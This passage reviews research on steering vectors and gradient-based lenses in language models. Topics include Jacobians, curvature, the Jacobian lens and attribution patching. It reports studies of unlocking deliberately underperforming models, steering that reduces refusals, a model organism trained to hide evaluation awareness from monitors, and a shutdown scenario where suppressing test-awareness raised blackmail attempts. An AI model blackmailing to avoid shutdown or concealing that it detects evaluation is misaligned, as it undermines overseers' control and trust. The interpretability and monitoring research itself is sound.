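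The gradient includes, through the Jacobian, how the later layers transform a change in the activations, whereas the logit lens treats the change as if it reached the unembedding unaltered. Billa also applied the unembedding to the steering vector itself and took the target token's score, which is close to a directional derivative with the later layers removed. This score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84, somewhat lower than the correlation for the accuracy measure.

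Billa also measured raw sensitivity. He pushed activations by 1% of their length in ten random directions and recorded how far the logits moved. Steering tended to work worst at the layers where the logits moved most, with correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 within the five families. Depth may explain some of this too, but a large response to random pushes is no sign that a particular vector will work. The lens also doesn't predict the effect at a chosen strength or which inputs will move the wrong way.

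### Recomputing the Jacobian along the path

If the gradient changes as the activation moves, a researcher can take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) do this in *Activation Flow* to recover abilities that a model hides. They locked Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in two ways, with a prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly and with fine-tuning that made it do so unless it received a password. The task was to use only a few questions with known answers to find one vector that makes a locked model answer multiple-choice science questions correctly.

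The procedure runs as follows for a single layer:

1. Run the locked model on k labelled questions and record the logits of the four answer letters for each, 4k numbers in all.
2. Set target logits. Wrong answers keep their logits, and the right answer gets one 5 above the highest of them.
3. Draw a straight line from the current logits to the targets and divide it into 40 steps.
4. Compute the Jacobian of the 4k logits with respect to a single vector x, added to the residual stream at the last position of every question. At the start x is zero.
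5. Solve for a small change in x that, according to this Jacobian, moves the logits to the next point on the line, and add it to x.
6. Return to step 4 with the new x until the line ends.

Although the logits are meant to follow a straight line, x generally follows a curve, because the Jacobian changes on the way. Step 5 also corrects earlier errors, since it aims from where the logits actually are rather than from where they should have been. (Integrated gradients also use slopes from many points, but they add them up along a path fixed in advance.)

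A one-dimensional example shows how extra gradient readings improve the estimate. Suppose the logit is tanh(x) and the target is 0.9. The slope at zero is 1, so a single step goes to x = 0.9, where the logit is only 0.72. With two steps, the first goes to x = 0.45, where the slope has fallen to 0.82. The lower slope makes the second step longer, and it ends at x = 1.03, where the logit is 0.77. More steps get closer to the exact answer, x = 1.47. No number of steps would reach a target of 2, because tanh never exceeds 1.

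Step 5 usually has many solutions, because x has thousands of coordinates and the targets set only 4k conditions. One option is to use the shortest solution. Another is to split the Jacobian into singular directions and use only the five with the largest gains. Each singular direction pairs a direction in activation space with a pattern of logit changes and a gain. Even a long move along a direction with a small gain has little effect, and Tan and colleagues suspected that such moves would fit quirks of the labelled questions.

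The method computes the direction from the average locked activation to the average shifted one. On new questions, it sets each activation's component along this direction to the shifted average's value, instead of simply adding x. It repeats the whole process at every layer and keeps the layer that does best on the labelled questions.

For the fine-tuned lock on Qwen with ten labelled questions, the five-direction rule reached an accuracy of 0.61 on new questions with 40 steps and 0.01 with a single step. The error correction raised accuracy on the prompt lock from 0.72 to 0.92. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy over all six locked models rose from 0.05 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for fine-tuning and 0.92 for the unlocked models. These scores measure the vector's usefulness, and only indirectly the error in the linear prediction, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.01 strongly suggests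 that the Jacobian at the start had become a poor approximation well before the end.

This approach requires extra computation and access to the model's internals. With 40 questions there are 160 logits, so at each layer tried, the backward method needs 160 sweeps per step and 6,400 for the whole path. Ordinary gradient descent on the distance to the same targets needs much less work per step but more steps, and it took 6.2 times as long as Activation Flow over the four Llama and Mistral locks. It was more accurate than Activation Flow with four labelled questions and less accurate with 40.

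A vector found by following the path accurately can still generalise poorly. The shortest-solution rule brought every logit to within 0.5 of its target in 179 of 180 trials with at least four questions. With 40 questions, it scored 0.92 on those questions and 0.61 on new ones, while the five-direction rule scored 0.84 and 0.85. Vectors fitted to a single question often made the model repeat that question's answer letter on new questions. On the fine-tuned Qwen lock, one-question vectors from the five-direction rule did this on 65 of 100 new questions. With one labelled question on the Qwen prompt lock, the shortest-solution rule scored 0.59 with a single step and 0.42 with 40 steps. Tan and colleagues suggest that the single step generalised better because it missed its targets and so did not overfit.

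## Curvature and erratic steering

As a steering vector grows, the gradient with respect to it changes, much faster in some directions than in others. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi and colleagues argue that this is why contrastive vectors often behave erratically. A small part of each vector lies along directions in which the gradient changes quickly, and in their tests, subtracting that part improved the generated text every time. Their evidence that subtraction helps is stronger than their evidence for the explanation, because the latter relies on a measure that doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

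### The steering Hessian

The target quantity is a loss, the negative log-probability of one target token, averaged over prompts. If v moves a distance s along a direction u of length 1, the loss L changes by approximately

s (∇L · u) + ½ s² (uᵀHu)

H is the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the coordinates of v. The first term is the linear prediction, and the second corrects it for curvature. The curvature along u is uᵀHu.

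H has a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue. The curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Azizi and colleagues rank the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and call the top 15 sharp and the bottom 15 flat.

Reversing u leaves the curvature uᵀHu unchanged, so curvature alone can't show which way to move along a sharp direction to improve the behaviour. That depends on the slope along u, which changes sign when u is reversed.

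### Two sources of curvature

Differentiating the gradient once more splits the steering Hessian exactly in two. For a single prompt steered at strength α,

H = α² [ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ_j (p_j − y_j) C_j ]

where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the steered activation, p is the list of next-token probabilities, y_j is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token, and C_j holds the second derivatives of logit j with respect to the activation.

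The first part, the Gauss-Newton term, comes from the softmax, so it would be there even if the later layers were linear. *FishBack* separately derives the same matrix to measure length by KL divergence at an earlier layer. Because the matrix measures length, its curvature is never negative. The second part, the downstream curvature, arises because the logits change nonlinearly with the steering vector, and it can have either sign.

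Azizi and colleagues say that the Gauss-Newton term typically dominates, though they don't report the size of each part. In their view, sharp directions are those in which the later layers greatly amplify a change. The amplification depends on J, which differs between inputs, so they expect sharp directions to have erratic effects and flat directions to have small but consistent ones.

This is only partly right. The Gauss-Newton term doesn't depend on the target token, so a sharp direction is one that changes the prediction a lot, in whatever way. That change can be large and still be consistent across prompts. Cai and colleagues point out that replacing J with −J leaves this kind of matrix unchanged while reversing every logit change. The average Gauss-Newton term over two prompts can therefore be the same whether a push has the same effect on both or opposite effects. Telling these cases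 apart requires comparing slopes prompt by prompt.

### Estimating and removing the sharp part

For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, the steering Hessian would have 3,584 rows and columns. Azizi and colleagues avoid forming it by taking differences between gradients:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + δu) − ∇L(v − δu)] / 2δ, with δ = 0.01

Computing the product of H with any direction u takes only two gradients. The Lanczos method picks the directions. It multiplies a starting vector by H, keeps the part of the result that is perpendicular to the directions already used, multiplies that by H, and so on. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of highest curvature, so the method finds these directions after a few steps. Forty steps reduce the problem to a 40 × 40 matrix whose eigenvectors are easy to compute. With 12 prompts, the 40 steps take 960 single-prompt gradients, or about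 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

The repair subtracts the part of the contrastive vector that lies along the sharp directions e₁ to e₁₅:

v_cleaned = v − Σ_i (e_i · v) e_i

This part makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Even at 5%, the cleaned vector is 97% as long as the original and points in nearly the same direction.

A small part of a steering vector can supply most of the curvature along it. Suppose a vector of length 1 has 5% of its squared length along a direction with curvature 4, and the rest along directions with curvature 0.05. The curvature along the vector is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25, and the 5% contributes about four-fifths of it. Removing that part leaves a curvature of about 0.05.

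Azizi and colleagues say the repair reduces curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. These figures are ratios of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth largest, not measured reductions. They compare the highest curvature any vector could have before the repair with the highest it could have afterwards. A contrastive vector starts well below the first limit because little of it lies along the sharp directions. If the top eigenvalue is 4 and the sixteenth is 1, a vector with 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions has a curvature of at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15. If its curvature is exactly 1.15, the repair lowers it only to 1. The true reduction could be smaller or larger than the published factor.

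### Results on generated text

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The four tasks were responding positively, correcting misconceptions instead of agreeing with them, replying respectfully to provocation, and refusing harmful requests. Each task had 20 contrastive pairs, 12 prompts for estimating the Hessian and 100 for evaluation, with no overlap. Testing three layers for each model and task gave 36 conditions, in which the researchers looked only at the first generated token. They also scored full responses on three of the tasks, in 25 conditions with 50 responses each.

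Curvature was very uneven in all 36 conditions. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated eigenvalue, ranged from 50 to 3,727. It depends on the number of Lanczos steps. In one check on refusal in Qwen, it rose from 766 after 20 steps to 1,488 after 80, as further steps revealed smaller eigenvalues. The sharp part's share of the squared length was more stable, at 4.61% after 40 steps and 4.78% after 60. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.98% for what seems to be the same vector and does not explain the difference.

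The cleaned vectors scored better than the originals in all 25 conditions with full responses. On one Mistral layer, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. On misconceptions, the contrastive vectors had made the model less honest, and the repair mostly limited the damage. A rerun with 200 prompts per condition found gains there of 0.011 to 0.089. Refusal changed the most:

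| Refusals of harmful requests | Qwen, layer 10 | Llama, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 78% | 62% |
| Contrastive vector | 44% | 24% |
| Contrastive vector, reversed | 68% | 38% |
| Sharp part removed | 98% | 74–76% |

The contrastive vector and its reverse both lowered refusals below the unsteered rate. If the vector simply pointed the wrong way, reversing it should have raised them. Curvature would lower refusals for both signs, because the s² term is the same for s and −s. On misconceptions, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 conditions and worse than the cleaned vector in 8.

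A vector that is too strong could also lower refusals whether it is added or subtracted. The refusal tests used a strength of 5, but at lower strengths the Qwen vector pushed towards refusal. Azizi and colleagues tried it on 100 safe questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process in Linux. At strength 1 it raised false refusals from 4% to 16%, and at strength 2 the model fully refused 53% of the questions. The cleaned vector led to 11% false refusals at strength 1 and 6% full refusals at strength 2. The contrastive vector therefore probably points the right way and fails at strength 5 because it is too strong.

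The repair may thus work partly by weakening the effect of steering at any given strength, in which case the contrastive vector might do as well at a lower strength. Comparing the two vectors, each at its best strength, would test this. The choice of direction does seem to matter, though, because removing only the sharpest one raised refusals on Qwen from 44% to 90%. Removing more directions isn't always better. On misconceptions in Llama, removing 25 gave worse results than no repair.

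Azizi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the steered and unsteered models. On Llama, removing the sharp part of the vector reduced this divergence by a factor of 3 to 4. They argue that the sharp part accounts for nearly all of the divergence, because steering with it alone produced about as much as steering with the whole vector. But they had stretched the sharp part to the length of the whole vector, about six times its original length, so the drop after removal is better evidence.

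### What the anti-steer rate counts

The claim that sharp directions reverse behaviour comes from the first-token tests. For each input, the researchers compute

Δ = P(target token) − P(opposite token)

The anti-steer rate is the share of inputs with Δ below zero, averaged over ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. For the sharp part scaled up to full length, the rate was between 53% and 100% in all 36 conditions.

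This rate depends on whether the steered model's Δ is below zero, not on whether steering lowered it. An input whose Δ rises from −0.3 to −0.1 therefore counts as anti-steered even though steering helped, while one whose Δ falls from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't count even though steering did harm. Earlier studies avoid this problem. Daniel Tan and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), look for a negative slope against steering strength. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) counts samples that move the wrong way relative to no steering, which were 29–43% of the total.

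Random vectors had anti-steer rates of 60–86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for sharp vectors were 86% or lower. At the layers where they did best, flat vectors still exceeded 50% for 4 of the 12 combinations of model and task, so by the same standard they would also reverse behaviour.

The highest rates are hard to interpret for another reason. On refusal in Llama, the sharp vectors had a rate of 100% at all three layers, including at strength 0.25. Either this weak steering was enough to flip the model's preference on every prompt, or the unsteered model already preferred the opposite token. The outcome was also the same on every prompt, so it was not erratic.

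Sentiment at layer 21 of Qwen gives better evidence that sharp vectors reverse the model's preference. The flat vector never produced a negative Δ, even at strength 0.25, while the sharp vector produced one 77% of the time. If the flat vector did little at that strength, the unsteered model must have preferred the target token on almost every prompt, and the sharp vector reversed that preference on most of them. The tests on full responses include an unsteered baseline, and the sharp vectors reduced honesty relative to it in all ten misconception conditions.

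The single target token "I" is a weak proxy for refusal. Measured by this token, the sharp vectors appeared to suppress refusal on Qwen and Llama, with anti-steer rates of 97–100%. But in full responses to the safe questions, the same kind of vector made both models refuse 95–97% of the time. At strength 5, it made 70–100% of responses to harmful requests incoherent. The sharp vectors seem to disrupt the model's output more than they reverse its behaviour.

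Azizi and colleagues checked whether the choice of token mattered in one condition, misconceptions at layer 14 of Llama, by using six to eight tokens for each side. The new sharp directions overlapped moderately with the old ones (average cosine 0.61), and the two cleaned vectors gave similar honesty scores, 0.83 and 0.85. They did not run this check for refusal.

### How a flat direction can have a large effect

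According to Azizi and colleagues, the flat directions lie close to the Jacobian's null space, the set of directions along which no logit changes to first order. A small push along such a direction should barely affect the target token. Yet the flat part of the contrastive vector, scaled up to full length, gave a Δ of 0.39 on the provocation task in Llama and 0.317 on misconceptions in Mistral, compared with −0.010 and −0.028 for the contrastive vectors themselves. The researchers conclude that the flat part holds the real behavioural signal and that the contrastive vectors had the wrong sign.

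The flat vector may have had very little effect. A vector with no effect would give the same Δ as the unsteered model, which could be 0.39. The paper reports no unsteered Δ that would rule this out.

If the effect is real, the flat directions are probably not as close to the null space as the researchers suggest, because low curvature does not imply a small slope. Suppose a direction raises only the target token's logit, by 1 per unit of strength, and the token starts with a probability p of 0.001. The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), or about 0.001, but its slope is −(1 − p), or almost −1. At strength 7 the token's probability reaches 0.52, so steering along this direction works very well even though it would count as flat.

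The researchers take the flat directions from the 40 that the Lanczos method produces, and this method finds extreme eigenvalues much sooner than those near zero. The flat directions are therefore the least curved of those 40, not of all 3,584. The researchers then stretch the flat part to the original vector's full length, which takes it beyond the range of a local approximation. If the flat part held 1% of the squared length, this would multiply it by 10, before any steering strength above 1. A forward-mode derivative along the flat vector would show how close it is to the null space.

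### High variance and high sensitivity

Azizi and colleagues found that the sharp directions in one Qwen layer overlap little with the directions along which activations vary most from text to text. Using 2,000 Wikipedia passages, they compared the 15 sharp directions with the 15 directions of highest variance. The average cosine was 0.077, about what two random sets would give.

Cai and colleagues define the two properties separately. Variance comes from the covariance matrix of the activations, which depends on the texts and on what the earlier layers write into the residual stream. Sensitivity comes from the matrix

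G = average of JᵀFJ

where F is the Fisher matrix of the next-token probabilities. G depends on how the later layers respond to a change. It has the same form as the Gauss-Newton term but leaves out the downstream curvature, and Cai and colleagues use it to weight errors when they fit a vector.

Suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, with sensitivities of 0.001 and 0.4. Moving the activations a distance of 1 changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about 0.0005 along the first direction and 0.2 along the second. The first sensitivity could be low because, for instance, later layers turn variation along that direction into an equal shift in every logit, which the softmax cancels. But a model can also rely heavily on a high-variance direction, so sensitivity can't be inferred from variance.

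Cai and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Only 1–2% of these vectors' squared length lies in the top tenth of directions by variance, compared with the roughly 10% expected for random vectors. Cai and colleagues warn that this small share can still account for a large share of the effect. If 2% of a vector's squared length lies along directions 100 times as sensitive as the rest, and the two parts don't interact, that 2% supplies about two-thirds of the sensitivity-weighted total.

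### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have replicated the repair yet, and Azizi and colleagues plan to release their code only on acceptance. The closest independent evidence comes from *FishBack*, which uses the Gauss-Newton matrix to choose a steering direction instead of cleaning an existing one. It looks for the vector that produces a set change in a concept while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. Every method in the comparison has to produce the same change in the concept, so a vector that does nothing can't come out best.

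*FishBack* used verb forms, such as "run" and "runs", as its concepts and measured side effects as the KL divergence among all unrelated tokens. At early and middle layers, contrastive vectors typically had 2.2 times the side effect of the new method on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times on Qwen3-8B. The new method did better than contrastive vectors in about 70% of cases on each model. These results support the idea that avoiding sensitive directions reduces side effects, at least for single-token predictions, but the experiments didn't test behaviour such as refusal or honesty in full responses.

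In a talk at ICML, Gao (2026) also attributed unstable steering to the geometry of a model's representations, but rejected the idea that the instability is noise. Gao pictures a cylinder with wedge-shaped sensitive regions around its axis. Pushing along the axis gives the most stable text. Pushing harder at right angles to the axis makes the target concept appear sooner, but the text also breaks down sooner. If the sharp directions behave the same way, removing them would make steering more stable but would also weaken the intended effect.

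## Reading activations with averaged gradients

A gradient computed for one target on a few prompts describes only those prompts. Averaging gradients over a large sample of text, separately for every token in the vocabulary, gives each token its own direction in activation space. Comparing an activation with these directions produces a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method as the Jacobian lens. Each direction can also serve as a steering vector, so the researchers could test a reading by adding, removing or swapping the directions for particular words and checking how the output changed.

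### Building the lens

For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues compute how a change in the residual stream at position t affects the final residual stream at position t′, which is t itself or any later position. They average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The result is one square matrix per layer. Reading an activation h then takes three steps:

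1. Multiply h by J_ℓ. This estimates what h would contribute to the final residual stream in an average context.
2. Apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score.
3. Sort the tokens by score and look at the top of the list.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the unembedding row for "the" is (1, 0), and the row for "spider" is (0, 1). At a middle layer the activation is (2, 0), and J_ℓ has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3). Multiplying the activation by J_ℓ gives (0.4, 1.8), so without normalisation "the" scores 0.4 and "spider" scores 1.8.

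The same scores come from comparing h with one direction per token. If u_w is the unembedding row for token w, its score is

u_w · (J_ℓ h) = v_w · h, with v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

For "spider", v_w is (0.9, 0.3), and its dot product with (2, 0) is again 1.8.

This token direction v_w is an average gradient. Before the final normalisation, the logit of w at position t′ is u_w · h_final(t′). Its gradient with respect to the stream at layer ℓ is the transposed Jacobian times u_w. Because u_w is the same for every prompt, averaging these gradients gives J_ℓᵀ u_w = v_w. Therefore, v_w is also the average gradient of the token's logit with respect to a steering vector added at a single position with strength 1.

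The model computes its actual logit after normalisation, which divides the final stream by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The exact gradient would therefore include the gain, vary in scale from prompt to prompt, and assign zero effect to any change that only made the final stream longer. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) includes the gain in the token direction where the model requires it, but omits the other two corrections.

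### What averaging keeps and what it hides

Suppose an activation contains a direction for France, and researchers average the Jacobian over ten prompts, each asking for a different fact about the country. On the prompt about its capital, the direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 1. On the prompt about its language, it raises "French" by 1, and so on. It also raises "France" by 0.3 on all ten prompts. Using only the Jacobian from the capital prompt, the lens would give "Paris". Averaged over all ten, the direction raises "France" by 0.3 and each answer by only 0.1, so the lens gives "France".

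Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians across contexts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the effects of how that prompt uses the concept. The average keeps mainly what the contexts have in common.

Averaging can hide effects that depend on context. Opposite effects cancel, as in any average of gradients, and a strong effect that occurs only in rare contexts nearly vanishes. The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single-token name in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. (Singular vectors of a Jacobian between two layers don't depend on the vocabulary, but they come without labels.) In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether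 the model or the lens is the cause.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Billa used it to predict which concepts can be steered. In the toy model, the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, because it doesn't account for what the later layers do with the first coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses nearly agree in the last several layers but differ more in earlier layers, where the logit lens becomes hard to interpret.

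The tuned lens also has a linear map for each layer, but its developers train the map to match the model's eventual output rather than to show what an activation contains. If a model is working out how many legs a spider has, a map trained this way matches the output better by turning the activation into "8" than into "spider". Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer.

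Wang and Reid compared the lenses on six kinds of task with known intermediate steps. They scored each lens from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the intermediate word at its best layer. On Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six. On two-step factual questions it scored 0.47, against 0.30 for the logit lens and 0.35 for the tuned lens. Its correction for later layers is sound in principle, but it didn't improve the reading as consistently on other designs. On the residual stream of Mamba-2, which has no attention, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on three of the six tasks, and on Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid, it did so on only one.

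### Swapping one word for another

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered "8". At intermediate layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the readings from Claude Opus 4.5 follow the order of the calculation. The top reading becomes 21 about 71% of the way through the model, then 42 a little later, and 49 only in the final layers.

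These words could be by-products that the model doesn't use. To find out, the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model. They find the amounts c_s and c_t of the source and target directions, v_s and v_t, that together best match the activation, exchange the two amounts, and write the result back:

h_new = h + (c_t − c_s) v_s + (c_s − c_t) v_t

The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. After the swap at every token position, the model answered "6". Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative produced the alternative's answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

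Swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly (such as "8" for "6"), by a median of about 17%. This suggests that later layers use the concept to find the answer. If the direction for "ant" worked only because it contained a little of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In a broader test with 16 types of question, though, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was weak before the swap, especially for number words.

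Token directions affect the average logit by definition, so some effect on the output is expected. Comparing them with other directions for the same concept is a more demanding test. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from differences between average activations, much like contrastive vectors, and split each one into a sum of at most 16 or 25 token directions, depending on the task, and a remainder. The token part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the squared length in a task where Sonnet 4.5 named an item it had been told to think of, and typically 10–15% in the two-step questions.

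| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Token part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with token directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to restore the token directions. Azizi and colleagues found that a small part of a contrastive vector caused much of the damage in steering. Here, a small part produces most of the intended effect, so removing every direction the output is sensitive to could remove that effect too.

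### Adding and removing words

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added a single token direction throughout the user's message. In most trials, the model named the added concept when it reported what it had noticed. When the concept was "lightning", the model did not use the word earlier in its response, so the direction had not simply made it say "lightning" everywhere.

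In the removal experiments, the researchers took out the ten strongest token directions at each position, across a band of layers, but spared words the model was already likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as deleting the whole set of active words, but the procedure leaves weaker directions and likely next words in place.

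Removing the directions for particular words can also test an explanation of the model's behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Early in the prompt, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed these and related directions and ran the scenario 180 times. The model said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so suspecting a test explains only part of its good behaviour.

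Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results through global workspace theory, an account from neuroscience in which a small shared channel makes selected information available to many specialised processes. The swap results do not depend on this analogy, which rests on token directions making up less than 10% of the variance in activations while feeding many different computations. Feed-forward blocks also amplify these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The lens itself may explain some of that amplification, because multiplying by J_ℓᵀ favours directions with large downstream effects.

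### A test with words chosen in advance

In the blackmail scenario, the researchers chose the words to remove from readings of the same prompts on which they tested the removal. A monitor would need words chosen beforehand. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They used a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to put the sign § in its answer when it treats a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The sign labels each response, so the researchers can check a detector against it.

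They tried 22 ways of scoring the lens by the probability it gives to words about evaluation or deployment. They measured AUC, the chance that a response with the sign gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Just before the model began its reasoning, the best of the 22 reached a median AUC of 0.717 over four benchmarks. A readout named after Anthropic reached 0.531. The 0.717 overstates performance because the best method was picked using the same data it was scored on. On one of the four benchmarks, the first word of the prompt predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a good score there is weak evidence that the lens works.

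The best of ten linear probes, which are simple classifiers or directions fitted to activations, had a median of 0.661. Donnelly and colleagues consider none of the methods reliable. The lens may have performed worse because they fitted it to the original Qwen model instead of the retrained one, and because the model might start to treat a prompt as a test only later in its reasoning.

### Directions that can be read but don't steer

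A correct reading doesn't guarantee that the model uses the word for the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the author, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

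A token can have a high reading on a prompt where steering along its lens vector v does not raise its logit. The reading is v · h, where h is the activation, while the first-order effect of steering along v is proportional to g · v, where g is the token's gradient on that prompt. Since v is the average of g over the prompts used to build the lens, the average of g · v over those prompts is v · v, which is positive. A small push along v therefore raises the token's logit on average, ignoring the final normalisation, but it may not do so on a particular prompt. For example, suppose the lens is built from two prompts, and g is (2, 0) on the first and (0, 0) on the second, so v is (1, 0). If the activation is (3, 0) on both prompts, the reading is 3 on both, but a small push along v has no first-order effect on the second.

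Wang and Reid found that reading concepts from Mamba models worked much better than steering with them. Instead of attention, these models have a recurrent state, a set of numbers in each layer that the model updates at every token. In Mamba-2, a lens for this state recovered intermediate concepts better than the residual lens on all six kinds of task, scoring 0.80 against 0.46 on arithmetic. But shifting the state from one concept's direction to another's produced the desired answer on only 1 of 90 two-step questions, the same as with random directions. On Pythia, where the lens also recovered concepts well, swaps worked on 3 of 80. These small models answered only about a quarter of such questions correctly before any edit, which limits how much a failed swap can show.

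The choice of edit also matters. Suppose the source and target directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation has a component of 1 along the source and 3 along the target. Exchanging the two moves the activation away from the target. Wang and Reid propose an edit that always pushes from the source direction a towards the target direction b:

h_new = h + |h · a| (b − a)

In the example, this changes the components to 0 and 4. On a task in which Mamba-2 names a member of a category, exchanging components in the recurrent state brought the target into the top five next tokens in 1 of 335 trials. The new edit did so in 258 trials, and the same edit with its direction reversed did so in none. The edits differ in size, which may explain part of the gain. But even at a small fixed size, the new edit improved the target's rank in 332 of the 335 trials. The state directions can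 therefore steer the model, at least towards naming a concept. On two-step questions, however, the same kind of edit often made models output the new concept itself, such as "Newton" when the answer should have been his first name.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports steering that failed at every strength. The researchers connected an image encoder to frozen language models through a small trained network, and averaged gradients over 23 images to get directions for words such as "dog" and "cat". In GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens distinguished dog patches from cat patches from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 of 78. Adding the "cat" direction to the image positions of a dog picture, at a fifth of the average activation length, raised the logit of "cat" above that of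 "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases. The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. At the same length, random directions, the unembedding row for "cat", and a contrastive vector each succeeded in at most one of 24 cases. The contrastive vector might have needed more strength, since a gradient is designed to have the largest effect for its length.

The same method on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength, though the models identified the animals correctly without steering. Lee and colleagues say that directions in these models can be used to read activations even when steering along them doesn't change the output at any strength. But they describe the readings as weak, and in the smallest model the lens distinguished dogs from cats only in the last layers, so the evidence is less clear than the claim suggests. The Qwen3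 models also differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training, so size may not be the reason steering had so little effect.

Averaging doesn't seem to explain the failure, because directions computed for individual images didn't work either. A small enough push along an image's own gradient should raise the logit of "cat", but the rise may be too small to change the answer, or it may level off as the push grows. The push could also raise the logit of "dog", since the direction comes from the logit of "cat" alone. Measuring both logits at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

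A reading shows that an activation has a component that usually promotes a word. Testing whether the model uses that component on a given prompt requires an intervention, and the results on Mamba-2 show that the model may use it even if one edit fails.

A direction can also steer well but read activations poorly. Donnelly and colleagues tested a contrastive direction for evaluation versus deployment on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Steering towards evaluation raised the share of answers with the § sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards deployment cut it to 0.9%. The same direction had an AUC of 0.477, no better than guessing, when used as a detector just before the model began its reasoning.

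## Tracing which parts of the model carry a steering effect

A steering vector enters the model at one layer, and its effect on the output depends on how the later attention and feed-forward blocks process it. Activation patching can show which of these blocks matter, but each test requires a separate run of the model. Neel Nanda's attribution patching (2023) uses a gradient to estimate the results of all the tests at once.

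### Estimating many patches from one gradient

For steering, the two runs to compare are a steered and an unsteered run on the same text. Suppose a block's output is u₀ without steering and u₁ with it. Copying u₁ into the unsteered run changes the target quantity F by approximately

(u₁ − u₀) · ∂F/∂u

where ∂F/∂u is the gradient in the unsteered run. One forward pass for each run and one backward pass are enough to estimate this change for every block.

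The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between u₀ and u₁. Suppose F = max(0, x − 1) and steering raises x from 0 to 3. The true change in F is 2, but the slope at x = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Using the slope at x = 3 instead gives 3. Attention can cause the same problem. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in its scores barely changes the weights, but a large change could shift them to another token.

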